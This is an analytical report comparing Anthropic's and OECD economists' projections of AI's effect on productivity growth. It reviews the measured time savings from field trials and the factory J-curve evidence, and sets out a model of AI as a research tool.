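The hours saved are almost equal, but Anthropic's total before any conversion is 18% and the OECD's is 9%. Nearly all of that difference comes from using the logarithm, which is equivalent to assuming that people will want five times as much of whatever AI makes five times faster. For gains as small as the OECD's, the logarithm hardly matters. If people wanted more of everything in the same proportions as before, the same hours would produce about 10% more with Anthropic's inputs and 8% more with the OECD's.

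Anthropic assumes very large gains on a small part of work, while the OECD assumes modest gains on a large part. Their totals are similar, but because the assumptions differ so much, they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmations of the same answer. If the OECD's 30% is the right gain for the tasks in Anthropic's data, Anthropic's total is far too high. If those tasks do take 80% less time with AI, the OECD's average is probably too low, unless AI helps much less with other tasks.

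The two sets of inputs also describe different economies in the 2030s. Under Anthropic's inputs, software developers produce several times as much per hour, while most other people's work changes little. Under the OECD's inputs, output per hour rises by at most about 35% on any task, but clerks, managers and analysts in most companies become more productive. Total productivity statistics could look the same in both cases, so if they matched one team's projection, that would not show which team was right about AI.

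### Exchanging one input at a time

Four of the inputs are numbers that fit into a single formula:

TFP gain over ten years = gain per task × share of work × adoption × share of costs saved

The last number in each calculation is 0.6 if AI saves only labor and 1 if it saves capital too. Anthropic's inputs give 1.61 × 11.2% × 100% × 0.6, or 10.8%. The OECD's fast scenario gives 0.30 × 50% × 60% × 1, or 9%. The table shows how replacing one input with its value from the other calculation changes each result.

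| Input borrowed from the other team | Anthropic's 1.1 points becomes | OECD's 0.9 points becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per task | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Share of work affected | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Adoption | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Share of costs saved | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Anthropic projects a gain of 1.1 points of TFP a year, and the OECD economists project 0.9. Their assumptions about adoption and about which inputs to count differ, but these differences happen to cancel out exactly. Anthropic assumes universal adoption but counts only labor (100% × 0.6 = 0.6), while the OECD economists assume 60% adoption but count all inputs (60% × 1 = 0.6). The gap therefore comes from the other two factors in the calculation. Anthropic's gain per task is 5.4 times the OECD's, and its share of work is 4.5 times smaller.

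The results of 0.2 and 4.8, which mix the two teams' numbers, are not serious projections. A TFP gain of 4.8 points a year would more than double output per hour in a decade, and it requires AI to save 80% of the time on half of all work. The 0.2 applies the OECD's cautious average gain to the small set of tasks for which people already use Claude most, where the gain is probably above average. Including more tasks means including more on which AI is less useful, so the gain per task should fall as the share of work rises. Each team's own pair of numbers therefore makes more sense than a mixture.

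In the slow scenario, the OECD economists project 0.3 points. Raising adoption from 30% to 100%, with everything else unchanged, would bring that to 1.0, almost as high as Anthropic's 1.1. Adoption can therefore account for most of the gap between Anthropic's projection and the bottom of the OECD range, but not for the small gap at the top.

Suppose that Anthropic's 11% of work lies entirely within the OECD's exposed 50%, and that the remaining 39%, the tasks without data, gets the OECD's 30% gain. The ten-year total would rise from 18% to about 30%, and Anthropic's estimate of the labor productivity gain would rise from 1.8 to 3.0 points a year. Those 3.0 points correspond to 1.8 points of TFP. This calculation still assumes universal adoption and no failures. With 60% adoption, the TFP gain would fall back to about 1.1 points.

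The teams also count from different starting points. Anthropic compares an economy without AI with one in which everybody uses it, so its 1.8 points include any gains already made by late 2025. The OECD team did much the same in its earlier papers, but the 2026 paper on trade by Filippucci and colleagues counts only the expected rise in adoption. This difference matters little so far, because few firms had adopted AI in their core functions when the projections began. If a tenth of Anthropic's total had already been realized, about 1.6 points a year would remain.

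### Which input matters most?

The gain per task matters most because the teams differ on it by a larger factor than on any other input. If both used the same gain, whatever its value, and kept their other inputs unchanged, the order of their projections would reverse, and the OECD's fast scenario would give about 4.5 times as much TFP growth as Anthropic's calculation.

Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers provides one such value, an 81% rise in pay per minute, or 0.59 in logarithms. Using 0.59 in both formulas gives 1.8 points of TFP a year with the OECD's other inputs and 0.4 with Anthropic's. The 1.8 is probably too high, since half of all work includes many tasks that suit AI less well than Merali's did. But the comparison shows that Anthropic's higher projection depends on very large savings on a few kinds of work, not on a broader view of what AI can do.

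Of the inputs, researchers can measure adoption soonest because official surveys already ask about it, but the results depend heavily on how adoption is defined. In 2024, according to Filippucci and colleagues, about 4% of US firms used AI in core functions and 9% used it for anything at all. In Europe the figures were 3% and 14%. The share of businesses using AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both places, and would reach about 60% in ten years if it continued along an S-shaped curve. That supports the fast scenario, though one year's increase is weak evidence for a ten-year path.

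Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much work involves AI than counts of firms that use it. Conversable Economist describes research by Alexander Bick and colleagues that asks workers in the United States and Europe whether they use generative AI and for how much of their working time. A larger share of workers use it in the United States than in Europe, and US users spend more of their working time using it.

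This kind of survey could test the share of work and adoption together. Anthropic's original inputs imply that AI will eventually speed up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. The OECD's fast scenario implies 30%, and its slow scenario about 10%. If workers were using AI for a quarter of their paid hours within a few years, both Anthropic's figure and the OECD's slow scenario would be too low. The comparison would be rough, because workers may use AI for an hour without saving much time.

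The gain per task will take longer to measure. Researchers have to recruit workers, give some of them AI, and check the finished work. By the time they publish, companies are using newer models.

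## How much time does AI save when it is measured?

Anthropic and the OECD economists disagree most about the gain per task, which is also the input researchers have tested most often. Nearly all trials have found smaller time savings than the 80% Claude estimated from its own conversations. The largest saving in a well-known trial is 56%, on a single programming exercise. In another trial, AI made experienced programmers slower.

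### How Anthropic checked Claude's estimates

In the first of two checks, Anthropic's researchers reworded the question and compared Claude's answers on 1,800 conversations. For example, one version asked how long an employee with appropriate skills would need, and another asked about a worker competent in the field. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Claude's estimates are therefore consistent, but they could still be consistently too high or too low.

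For the second check, the researchers used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Each ticket describes a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the developers had recorded both their own time estimate and the time the work took. Claude estimated the time from only the title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put every task in the right order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to the actual one. The gap was wider on a measure that also reflects how much longer one task is than another, where Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67.

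Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were more often too high than too low. The average task in the Claude conversations would take a professional 1.4 hours. That is probably short for a software ticket, in which case this bias would exaggerate the time savings.

A correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high on average. If Claude had doubled every estimate, both of its scores would be the same. The result supports only the claim that Claude can roughly sort programming tasks by length, and there is no similar test for legal work or teaching.

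The check also covers only Claude's estimate of the time a task takes *without* AI, because the tickets record how long the task took a developer. The 80% figure depends equally on the time *with* AI, which Claude inferred from the transcript. Nobody has compared that inferred time with a record of what the users did, including after they closed the chat.

METR avoided part of this problem in its study of seven of its own staff. The researcher measured how long they worked by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed something into Claude Code, instead of asking an AI model. A model still estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. By this measure, the staff did their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January 2026, saving 33% to 92% of the time. Anthropic's 80% is inside that range, but in most of 34 test cases the model's estimate of the time without AI was longer than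 a human's.

### The trials from before 2025

Economists most often cite trials that tested AI from 2020 to 2023. Alex Imas's running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarizes these trials. The last column of this table converts extra output into time saved per unit of work so that the results are on one scale.

| Work | Participants | AI tested | Result | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
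| Customer support | 5,172 agents | GPT-3 generation | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour | about 13% |
| Professional writing | 444 professionals | first ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% less time | 40% |
| Programming exercise | 95 developers | early GitHub Copilot | 56% less time | 56% |
| Programming at three companies | almost 5,000 developers | early GitHub Copilot | 26% more completed changes | about 21% |
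| Consulting exercises | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | 25% less time | 25% |

The customer-support result comes from a staggered rollout at a large software firm. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents who had an AI assistant with agents who did not yet have one. Inexperienced agents resolved 30% to 35% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained almost nothing.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments, such as a press release, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users finished faster, and graders who did not know who had used AI rated their work higher. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar trial at Boston Consulting Group and included a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. On that task, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without, apparently because they trusted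 a confident wrong answer.

The 56% figure comes from an exercise in which every developer built the same small web server. Because only 95 developers took part, the plausible range is wide, from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, traces how the figure became the most repeated in the field and notes that the later trials at three companies found a gain roughly half as large. When the results are put on the same scale, the drop is larger, from 56% to 21%.

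Part of that drop arises because Zheyuan Cui and colleagues' company trials counted everything developers finished in a normal week, and that week included meetings, planning and other work that Copilot did not speed up. If programming takes up half of the week and the rest takes as long as before, an overall saving of 21% requires a saving of about 41% on programming. That is a respectable gain for a tool that mostly completed lines of code, but it is about half of Anthropic's 80%.

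### The programmers who slowed down

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known exception to these gains. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

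Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. That estimate was off by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious about every survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). They also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI help than someone writing a web server from scratch.

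In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

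METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

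Suppose AI saves 4% on the tasks developers submit and 90% on those they hold back, like the one that would shrink from 20 hours to 2. If the tasks held back make up a tenth of the developers' work, measured in hours without AI, the true saving is about 13%. If they make up three tenths, it is about 30%. METR's raw result of 4% is therefore compatible with a much larger gain, but reaching 80% would take extreme selection.

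### Field studies of current agents

Old trials may understate what AI can do now. They tested models that few people would choose today, mostly in chat windows or code-completion tools. An agent can take a description of a bug, find the cause, change several files and run the tests. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) described the economic research as entirely about older kinds of tools.

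Trials like METR's also give people one task at a time, while someone using agents can start several at once. The METR employee with the largest speedup had an average of more than two agents running at once.

The best evidence on agents in ordinary work comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used data on engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests (proposed changes to a program) the adopters would have merged into their programs without the tools. Over the next four months, adopters merged about 24% more than predicted, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading.

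If the engineers' hours stayed the same, 24% more output means 19% less time per pull request. If programming is again taken as roughly half of the job, that means about 39% less time spent on programming.

These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those had saved. But the figure may be too high, because the engineers chose whether to adopt the new tool, and people often take up a tool just when they have a lot of suitable work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method on a date before the rollout and found no false effect, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

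*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger effects among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work independently brought it to 180%. Producing 180% more commits in the same hours would mean 64% less time for each, which is closer to Anthropic's figure than any of the trial results are. But a commit can be as small as a corrected typo, and an agent may split its work into more commits than a person would.

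A better model does not always make a visible difference. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of these users. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

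This outcome had little room to improve because the share was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua examined, developers merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The study also compares two strong models rather than AI with no AI. It is a useful warning against treating benchmark scores as measures of productivity, but weak evidence that progress between 2023 and 2026 made no difference.

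Recent experiments are scarcer outside programming. The strongest is Merali's trial, in which consultants, analysts and managers did their tasks better and in about 45% less time with AI. Their pay per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 146%, so measuring time alone would have missed almost half of the gain.

Imas reports that in a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support reduced the number of breast scan readings by radiologists by 44%. Claude's estimate of the time saved on checking diagnostic images was only 20%. The two figures measure different things, because the Swedish system was specialized software that often replaced a second radiologist. Still, Claude's estimates may miss large savings from AI other than chatbots.

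The evidence on finished work therefore supports time savings of roughly 20% to 45% on suitable tasks, and more for some programming. This range is much closer to the OECD's assumed 30% gain than to Anthropic's figure of 80%.

### Why the measured savings are smaller than 80%

Some of the missing time goes into editing outside the chat or into later conversations about the same task, neither of which Anthropic's method counts. Checking the AI's work also takes time. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing code for statistical analysis. Agents removed almost all the failures in which the code did not run or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong number. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones a researcher will find only by checking work that seems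 fine.

People also use AI for the tasks where it helps most, and then do more of those tasks because they take less time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains how this inflates estimates, with the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour. A pull request used to take five hours and takes one with AI, a saving of 80%.

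1. Before AI, the engineer wrote 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. The same work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer does the *old* tasks 1.67 times as fast.
2. With AI, the engineer writes 4 documents and 4 pull requests. Without AI, this would take 24 hours, so the engineer does the *new* tasks 3 times as fast.
3. The value of the day's work rises by an amount in between. If documents and pull requests complement each other in the usual way (an elasticity of one), it rises 2.24 times.

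An estimate from transcripts resembles the second calculation, because it measures how long today's tasks would have taken by hand, even though nobody would have spent 24 hours on them. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, employees said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks" when they are worth doing only because they take so little effort with AI. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats its own estimates of this kind as an upper bound on time saved.

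Anthropic partly avoids the problem by weighting its estimates of time saved using a fixed list of occupational tasks. METR argues that the problem still occurs within each task, because people probably shift toward the cases where AI saves the most time. It concludes that Anthropic's total is probably too high.

The size of this error is unknown, because nobody has measured how the tasks in the conversations differ from the rest of the work in each category. A trial that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI would help, but only if people agreed to follow the assignment even when it meant using AI for unsuitable tasks or doing suitable ones without it.

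### From faster work to more output

In software, much of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues measured how much activity rose at each stage among developers who used all three kinds of AI tools.

| Stage | Activity after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
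| Releases | 1.3 times |

People still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when a product is ready. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. That implies a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 Anthropic used in its lower estimates, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because Demirer and colleagues studied successive stages of one process rather than separate tasks in a job.

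They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find an audience. The data leave out software that companies build for internal use, where AI could be doing more good.

Book publishing has followed a similar path. Imas describes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. But readers choose from the best books, and the best thousand new books each month in a category were better than before. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually benefit considerably from the wider choice, despite the lower average quality.

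METR (2026) examines a more extreme case, an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged in the second quarter of 2026, and uses a formula to convert it into a gain for their work as a whole. If coding was half of the job before AI, the formula gives 2.7 to 2.9 times as much output for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. That is still a large gain, but it holds only if the additional code is worth having and people divide their time well. METR's researchers disagree with each other about the estimate.

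Workers seem to distinguish speed from value when researchers ask about both. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. Even these lower estimates may be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own employees, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

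### Slack, new tasks and pay

Across the whole workforce, the reported savings are much smaller. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers, conducted for the country's central bank. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average. Across all the workers surveyed, the average reduction was 1.4%.

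Savings of 3.8% and 80% are compatible because the first is a share of all working time and the second is a share of the time spent on particular tasks. If AI saves 80% of the time on the tasks it is used for, a worker who saves 3.8% overall uses it for tasks that once took about 5% of the week, or two hours out of 40. If it saves 30%, those tasks took about 13% of the week, or five hours. Suh and Oh found that AI assists most users for a significant amount of time each day, which fits the second case better.

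The same workers estimated how much their output had changed since they got AI, and the correlation between that change and the time they saved was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the saved time as leisure on the job. If so, workers benefit, but the gain doesn't appear in productivity statistics because employers pay for the same hours and get the same output. Both projections assume that people use the saved time to produce more.

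The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because workers had to guess both numbers, and random errors in either one push a correlation toward zero. More than a third of users reported that their output had fallen, and many of them said this was because they were not yet used to the tools, which could change with practice.

Denmark has better records, and in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers there in 11 occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, to monthly data on their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, using AI had made no detectable difference to pay or hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of intensive users and of workers who reported large gains, according to an abstract of the pair's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

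Pay is an imperfect guide to output because employers can keep the benefit of higher productivity. The 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* put the average time saving at 3%. Employers would have had to pass on two thirds of that in higher wages for the effect on pay to reach 2%. Workers whose pay stays the same also have little reason to tell their employer about the time they save.

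Some of the time saved went into new work. About 8% of Danish chatbot users had taken on tasks they had not done before, such as checking AI's output or building it into their team's routines, according to Imas' summary. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not add or cut staff relative to other workplaces. But the records end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use, so they describe the effect of early chatbots.

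Imas describes seven field experiments from 2023 and 2024 that measured AI's effect on a company's sales. Customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. The gain to the economy is smaller if some of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult through WhatsApp. After five months, the 640 businesses in the trial showed no significant average change in revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse.

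## Could AI lower productivity at first and raise it for longer later?

Neither Anthropic nor the OECD economists count the cost of reorganizing a company around AI, which could hold productivity down for years. They also leave out AI's help with research, which could keep raising productivity long after every firm has adopted AI. The other three papers in Schief's session deal with these two effects.

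### What happened in factories that adopted AI

Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and three co-authors worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity was lower at first where plants used more AI, but early adopters still in business a few years later had grown faster than other firms. Economists call this path a J-curve because its graph dips before it climbs.

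The AI in these factories consisted of cameras that spot defects, automated vehicles, and software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. The factories were not using chatbots, which did not yet exist in their current form. In the companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

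Comparing plants with and without AI would be misleading, since well-run plants are more likely to buy AI and would be more productive even without it. The researchers tried three ways to address this. Each gives the difference in TFP associated with one standard deviation more AI use, a unit based on how much AI use varies across plants.

| Method | Comparison | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|---|
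| Controls | Plants in 2021 that were alike in size, equipment, management and other technology | 1.33% lower |
| Change over time | The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
| Instrument | Plants whose managers did or did not name a lack of AI skills as an obstacle | about 44% lower |

The 1.33% is a correlation across plants in a single year, so it does not show that a typical plant lost 1.33% of its productivity after installing AI.

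The third method is meant to isolate AI's effect on productivity. Managers who see no shortage of AI skills are more likely to adopt AI, and McElheran and colleagues argue that these skills have little to do with how well the plant runs otherwise. If so, any difference in productivity between plants whose managers see a shortage and plants whose managers don't must come from AI. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the skills, which make up about 3% of the sample and tend to have less of their information in digital form than the average plant. Companies that would have adopted AI anyway probably did much better.

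The 44% also calls for caution because it rests on a small difference in AI use. Plants without a reported skills shortage used only about 8% more AI than the others, and the method divides the productivity gap between the two groups by that difference, so a gap of about 5% is enough to produce the 44%. If the plants without a shortage were 2% less productive for some unrelated reason, that alone would account for about two fifths of the estimated effect.

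McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make one-off products and in firms with a single plant. In both groups, having the skills did not lead to more AI use and made no clear difference to productivity, which supports their assumption. All three methods point to a loss, so the direction is fairly convincing, but the loss for a typical adopter is probably much closer to 2% than to 44%.

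### Why productivity falls first

The dip is partly a real loss of output and partly a measurement problem. Suppose a factory with 100 workers produces $20 million a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the production line instead, output falls to $18 million while total hours stay the same, so measured labor productivity drops by 10%. But the ten workers have produced a better way of running the factory, which is valuable even though statisticians do not count it as output.

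The next year everyone returns to production, and the new line raises output to $23 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, from 18 to 23, although the factory is only 15% more productive than it was at the start. Unmeasured investment like this makes productivity look too low during the change and its growth look too fast afterwards.

McElheran and colleagues think real disruption matters more than mismeasurement in their data. Factories with more AI held more half-finished goods, a sign that production was running less smoothly. They also bought more robots and cut staff in the short run. AI itself can waste output while it learns, because a system that adjusts a machine's settings has to try some bad ones to find better ones.

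Older plants lost the most. Many relied on routines such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. In one car factory the researchers cite, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so engineers could find the causes. Older plants that adopted AI tended to drop such practices, and so lost some of what their workers knew about production.

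The December 2025 draft attributes roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants to dropping the old practices, or 32 percentage points of a 68% loss. The abstract on the American Economic Association's session page gives about one third, which is the better figure because losses compound. Dropping the old practices takes productivity from 100 to 68, a fall of 32%, and everything else takes it from 68 to 32, a fall of about 53%.

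### Do the gains arrive later?

Among firms that survived from 2017 to 2021, those that used AI in 2017 grew faster in employment, sales and labor productivity. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more labor productivity growth over the four years. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also had smaller initial losses, perhaps because they could spread the cost of AI over more sales.

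"The main tradeoff we see is, can you weather the adjustment period," McElheran said in NPR's *5 papers from the Super Bowl of Economics* (2026). An average that leaves out firms that did not survive that period can overstate AI's benefit. Suppose AI makes five firms grow by 10% and five others shrink by 10%, and three of the shrinking firms close. The seven survivors grow by 4.3% on average, but the average effect on all ten is zero. McElheran and colleagues do not know when each firm adopted AI or when the gains outweighed the losses, so they can show that survivors grew faster, but not that those firms completed a J-curve.

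AI may also raise productivity at a company's other plants. Plants without AI had about 40% higher labor productivity if other plants in the same company used it. That estimate relies on a similar instrument and needs the same caution, but if it is even partly right, the company as a whole loses less productivity than its AI-using plants do.

### What a J-curve would do to the projections

Both projections are averages over ten years, so a dip that ends within the decade changes when the gains arrive but not their average. Suppose firms across the economy move 2% of working hours from production to reorganizing around AI. Output per hour falls once by 2%, then recovers when those hours return to production. If firms are still spending those hours on reorganizing in year ten, average growth over the decade will be 0.2 percentage points a year lower. That would be a small part of McCrory's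 1.8 points but a large part of the 0.3 at the bottom of Schief's range.

Generative AI may involve less disruption than industrial AI. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the session, points out that generative AI often reaches workers as an update to software they already use, on computers they already have.

This is a good reason to expect fast adoption, but not necessarily small adjustment costs. A lawyer can start using a chatbot in a minute, but the firm still has to decide who checks the chatbot's drafts, how to train junior staff, and what to charge for work that no longer takes many hours. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan. She said it "requires systemic change". A company that skips these changes may avoid the dip but miss most of the later gain.

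### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

Martin Neil Baily and his co-authors ask how long AI's effect on growth could last. They contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity once, with two inventions that raised growth for longer. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to a long series of inventions, such as electric motors and factories redesigned around them. The microscope made research itself more productive.

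Economists call the dynamo a general-purpose technology. Such a technology spreads widely, prompts other innovations and keeps improving. The microscope is an "invention in the method of invention", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. A technology can be both, either or neither, as in this classification, which Bontadini and colleagues adapted from earlier work:

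| | Does not speed up invention | Speeds up invention |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Bessemer converter (for making steel) | Hybrid corn (a method of breeding better varieties) |
| Wide use | Steam power, electricity | Computers, deep learning |

The difference for growth becomes clear over long periods. A light-bulb technology that adds 2% to output per hour over ten years and then stops still leaves the economy 2% richer after thirty years. If research normally raises productivity by 1% a year, a tool that makes research 20% more productive raises growth to 1.2% a year. The gain from that tool is also about 2% after ten years, but about 6% after thirty.

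There is a fairly strong case that generative AI resembles the dynamo. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of products built on language models, from chat interfaces to agents that write and test code. The technology also keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024. A $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, while a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a calculation fell by about a fifth a year.

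Their evidence that AI is like the microscope, a tool for discovery, is weaker. Generative AI can fill in missing parts of telescope images, simulate drug trials and draft grant applications. Scientists account for a much larger share of Claude use than of the workforce, and from 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls. But these figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover. AI-related patents rose by about 50%, but mostly before 2020, years before ChatGPT.

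Baily and colleagues also list reasons for caution. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out basic computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity boom from information technology came about fifty years later. Companies are spending heavily on data centers, which will be hard to put to other uses if demand is lower than expected. Researchers disagree about whether language models can discover the laws behind what they observe or only apply a large collection of rules of thumb.

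### A model in which AI helps to produce knowledge

Bontadini and colleagues estimate how AI could affect growth through its use as a research tool. They divide the economy into an upstream part, which produces knowledge, and a downstream part, which uses it to make everything else. Knowledge here means anything of lasting commercial value that is not a physical object, including software, product designs, brands and research results. Much of the upstream part consists of departments inside ordinary companies, such as a carmaker's design studio.

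AI then raises labor productivity through two channels:

production effect = upstream share of the economy × extra upstream TFP growth

use effect = production effect ÷ labor share

The use effect exists because faster progress upstream makes software and designs cheaper relative to other things, so companies elsewhere buy more of them. (Strictly, the use effect depends on the share of income that goes to owners of knowledge assets, but Bontadini and colleagues assume that this equals the upstream share.) For the United States, the calculation runs as follows:

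1. The upstream part makes up about 15% of the economy.
2. AI raises its TFP growth, relative to the rest of the economy, by 2.5 percentage points a year.
3. The production effect is 15% × 2.5, or 0.38 points.
4. With a labor share of 0.6, the use effect is 0.38 ÷ 0.6, or 0.63 points.
5. Together they add about 1 point a year to labor productivity growth.

For Europe, Bontadini and colleagues assume an upstream share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point. The same steps give 0.10 + 0.17, or about 0.3 points a year.

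One point a year is less than McCrory's 1.8, but the gain continues after everyone has adopted AI, for as long as AI keeps upstream productivity growing faster. Twenty years at 1 point would raise output per hour by about 22%, slightly more than ten years at 1.8 points. The model does not include a timeline for reaching this pace.

The two figures can't simply be added together, because they partly count the same thing. Software developers contribute almost a fifth of Anthropic's estimate, and their work is also central to the upstream sector. When an accountant saves time with AI software, Anthropic counts the time saved, while Bontadini and colleagues count the use of the software.

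The 2.5-point advantage is the weakest part of the calculation. TFP in the US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in the whole business sector from 2012 to 2017, and 4.7 points faster from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase, 2.6 points, to generative AI. They apply it to all knowledge production, including marketing and industrial design, although the figure comes from industries that make up only about 6% of the economy. If AI speeds up only software, the upstream share falls to about 5% and the estimate falls from 1 point a year to 0.33.

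They note that the prices of knowledge assets fell by a similar amount relative to other prices, 2.5 points a year between 2019 and 2022. But this decline reflects the sector's entire advantage, including any it had before generative AI, so it does not confirm that AI added 2.5 points.

### Has AI already produced half of US productivity growth?

US labor productivity in the business sector outside farming grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2% a year from 2017 to 2024. In the same paper, Bontadini and colleagues calculate that producing and using software contributed 0.4 percentage points of the earlier growth and 1 point of the later growth. Software therefore accounts for half of the growth since 2017 and half of the increase in the growth rate.

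Software's contribution is large because the industry was already large when AI arrived. Steam engines improved quickly in the late 18th century, but producing them made up only about 0.2% of the British economy, so they added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. By 2024, software made up about 6% of the US business economy, and companies' stock of it was growing by almost 10% a year.

Software is not the same as AI, but in *AI as Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, their slides for the Philadelphia session, Corrado, Bontadini and colleagues (2025) describe the full point a year as AI's contribution since 2017. The longer paper, however, acknowledges that linking the acceleration to advances in AI would require further research. The 2026 abstract by Bontadini and colleagues keeps the finding about software but omits the forecasts of 1 and 0.3 points.

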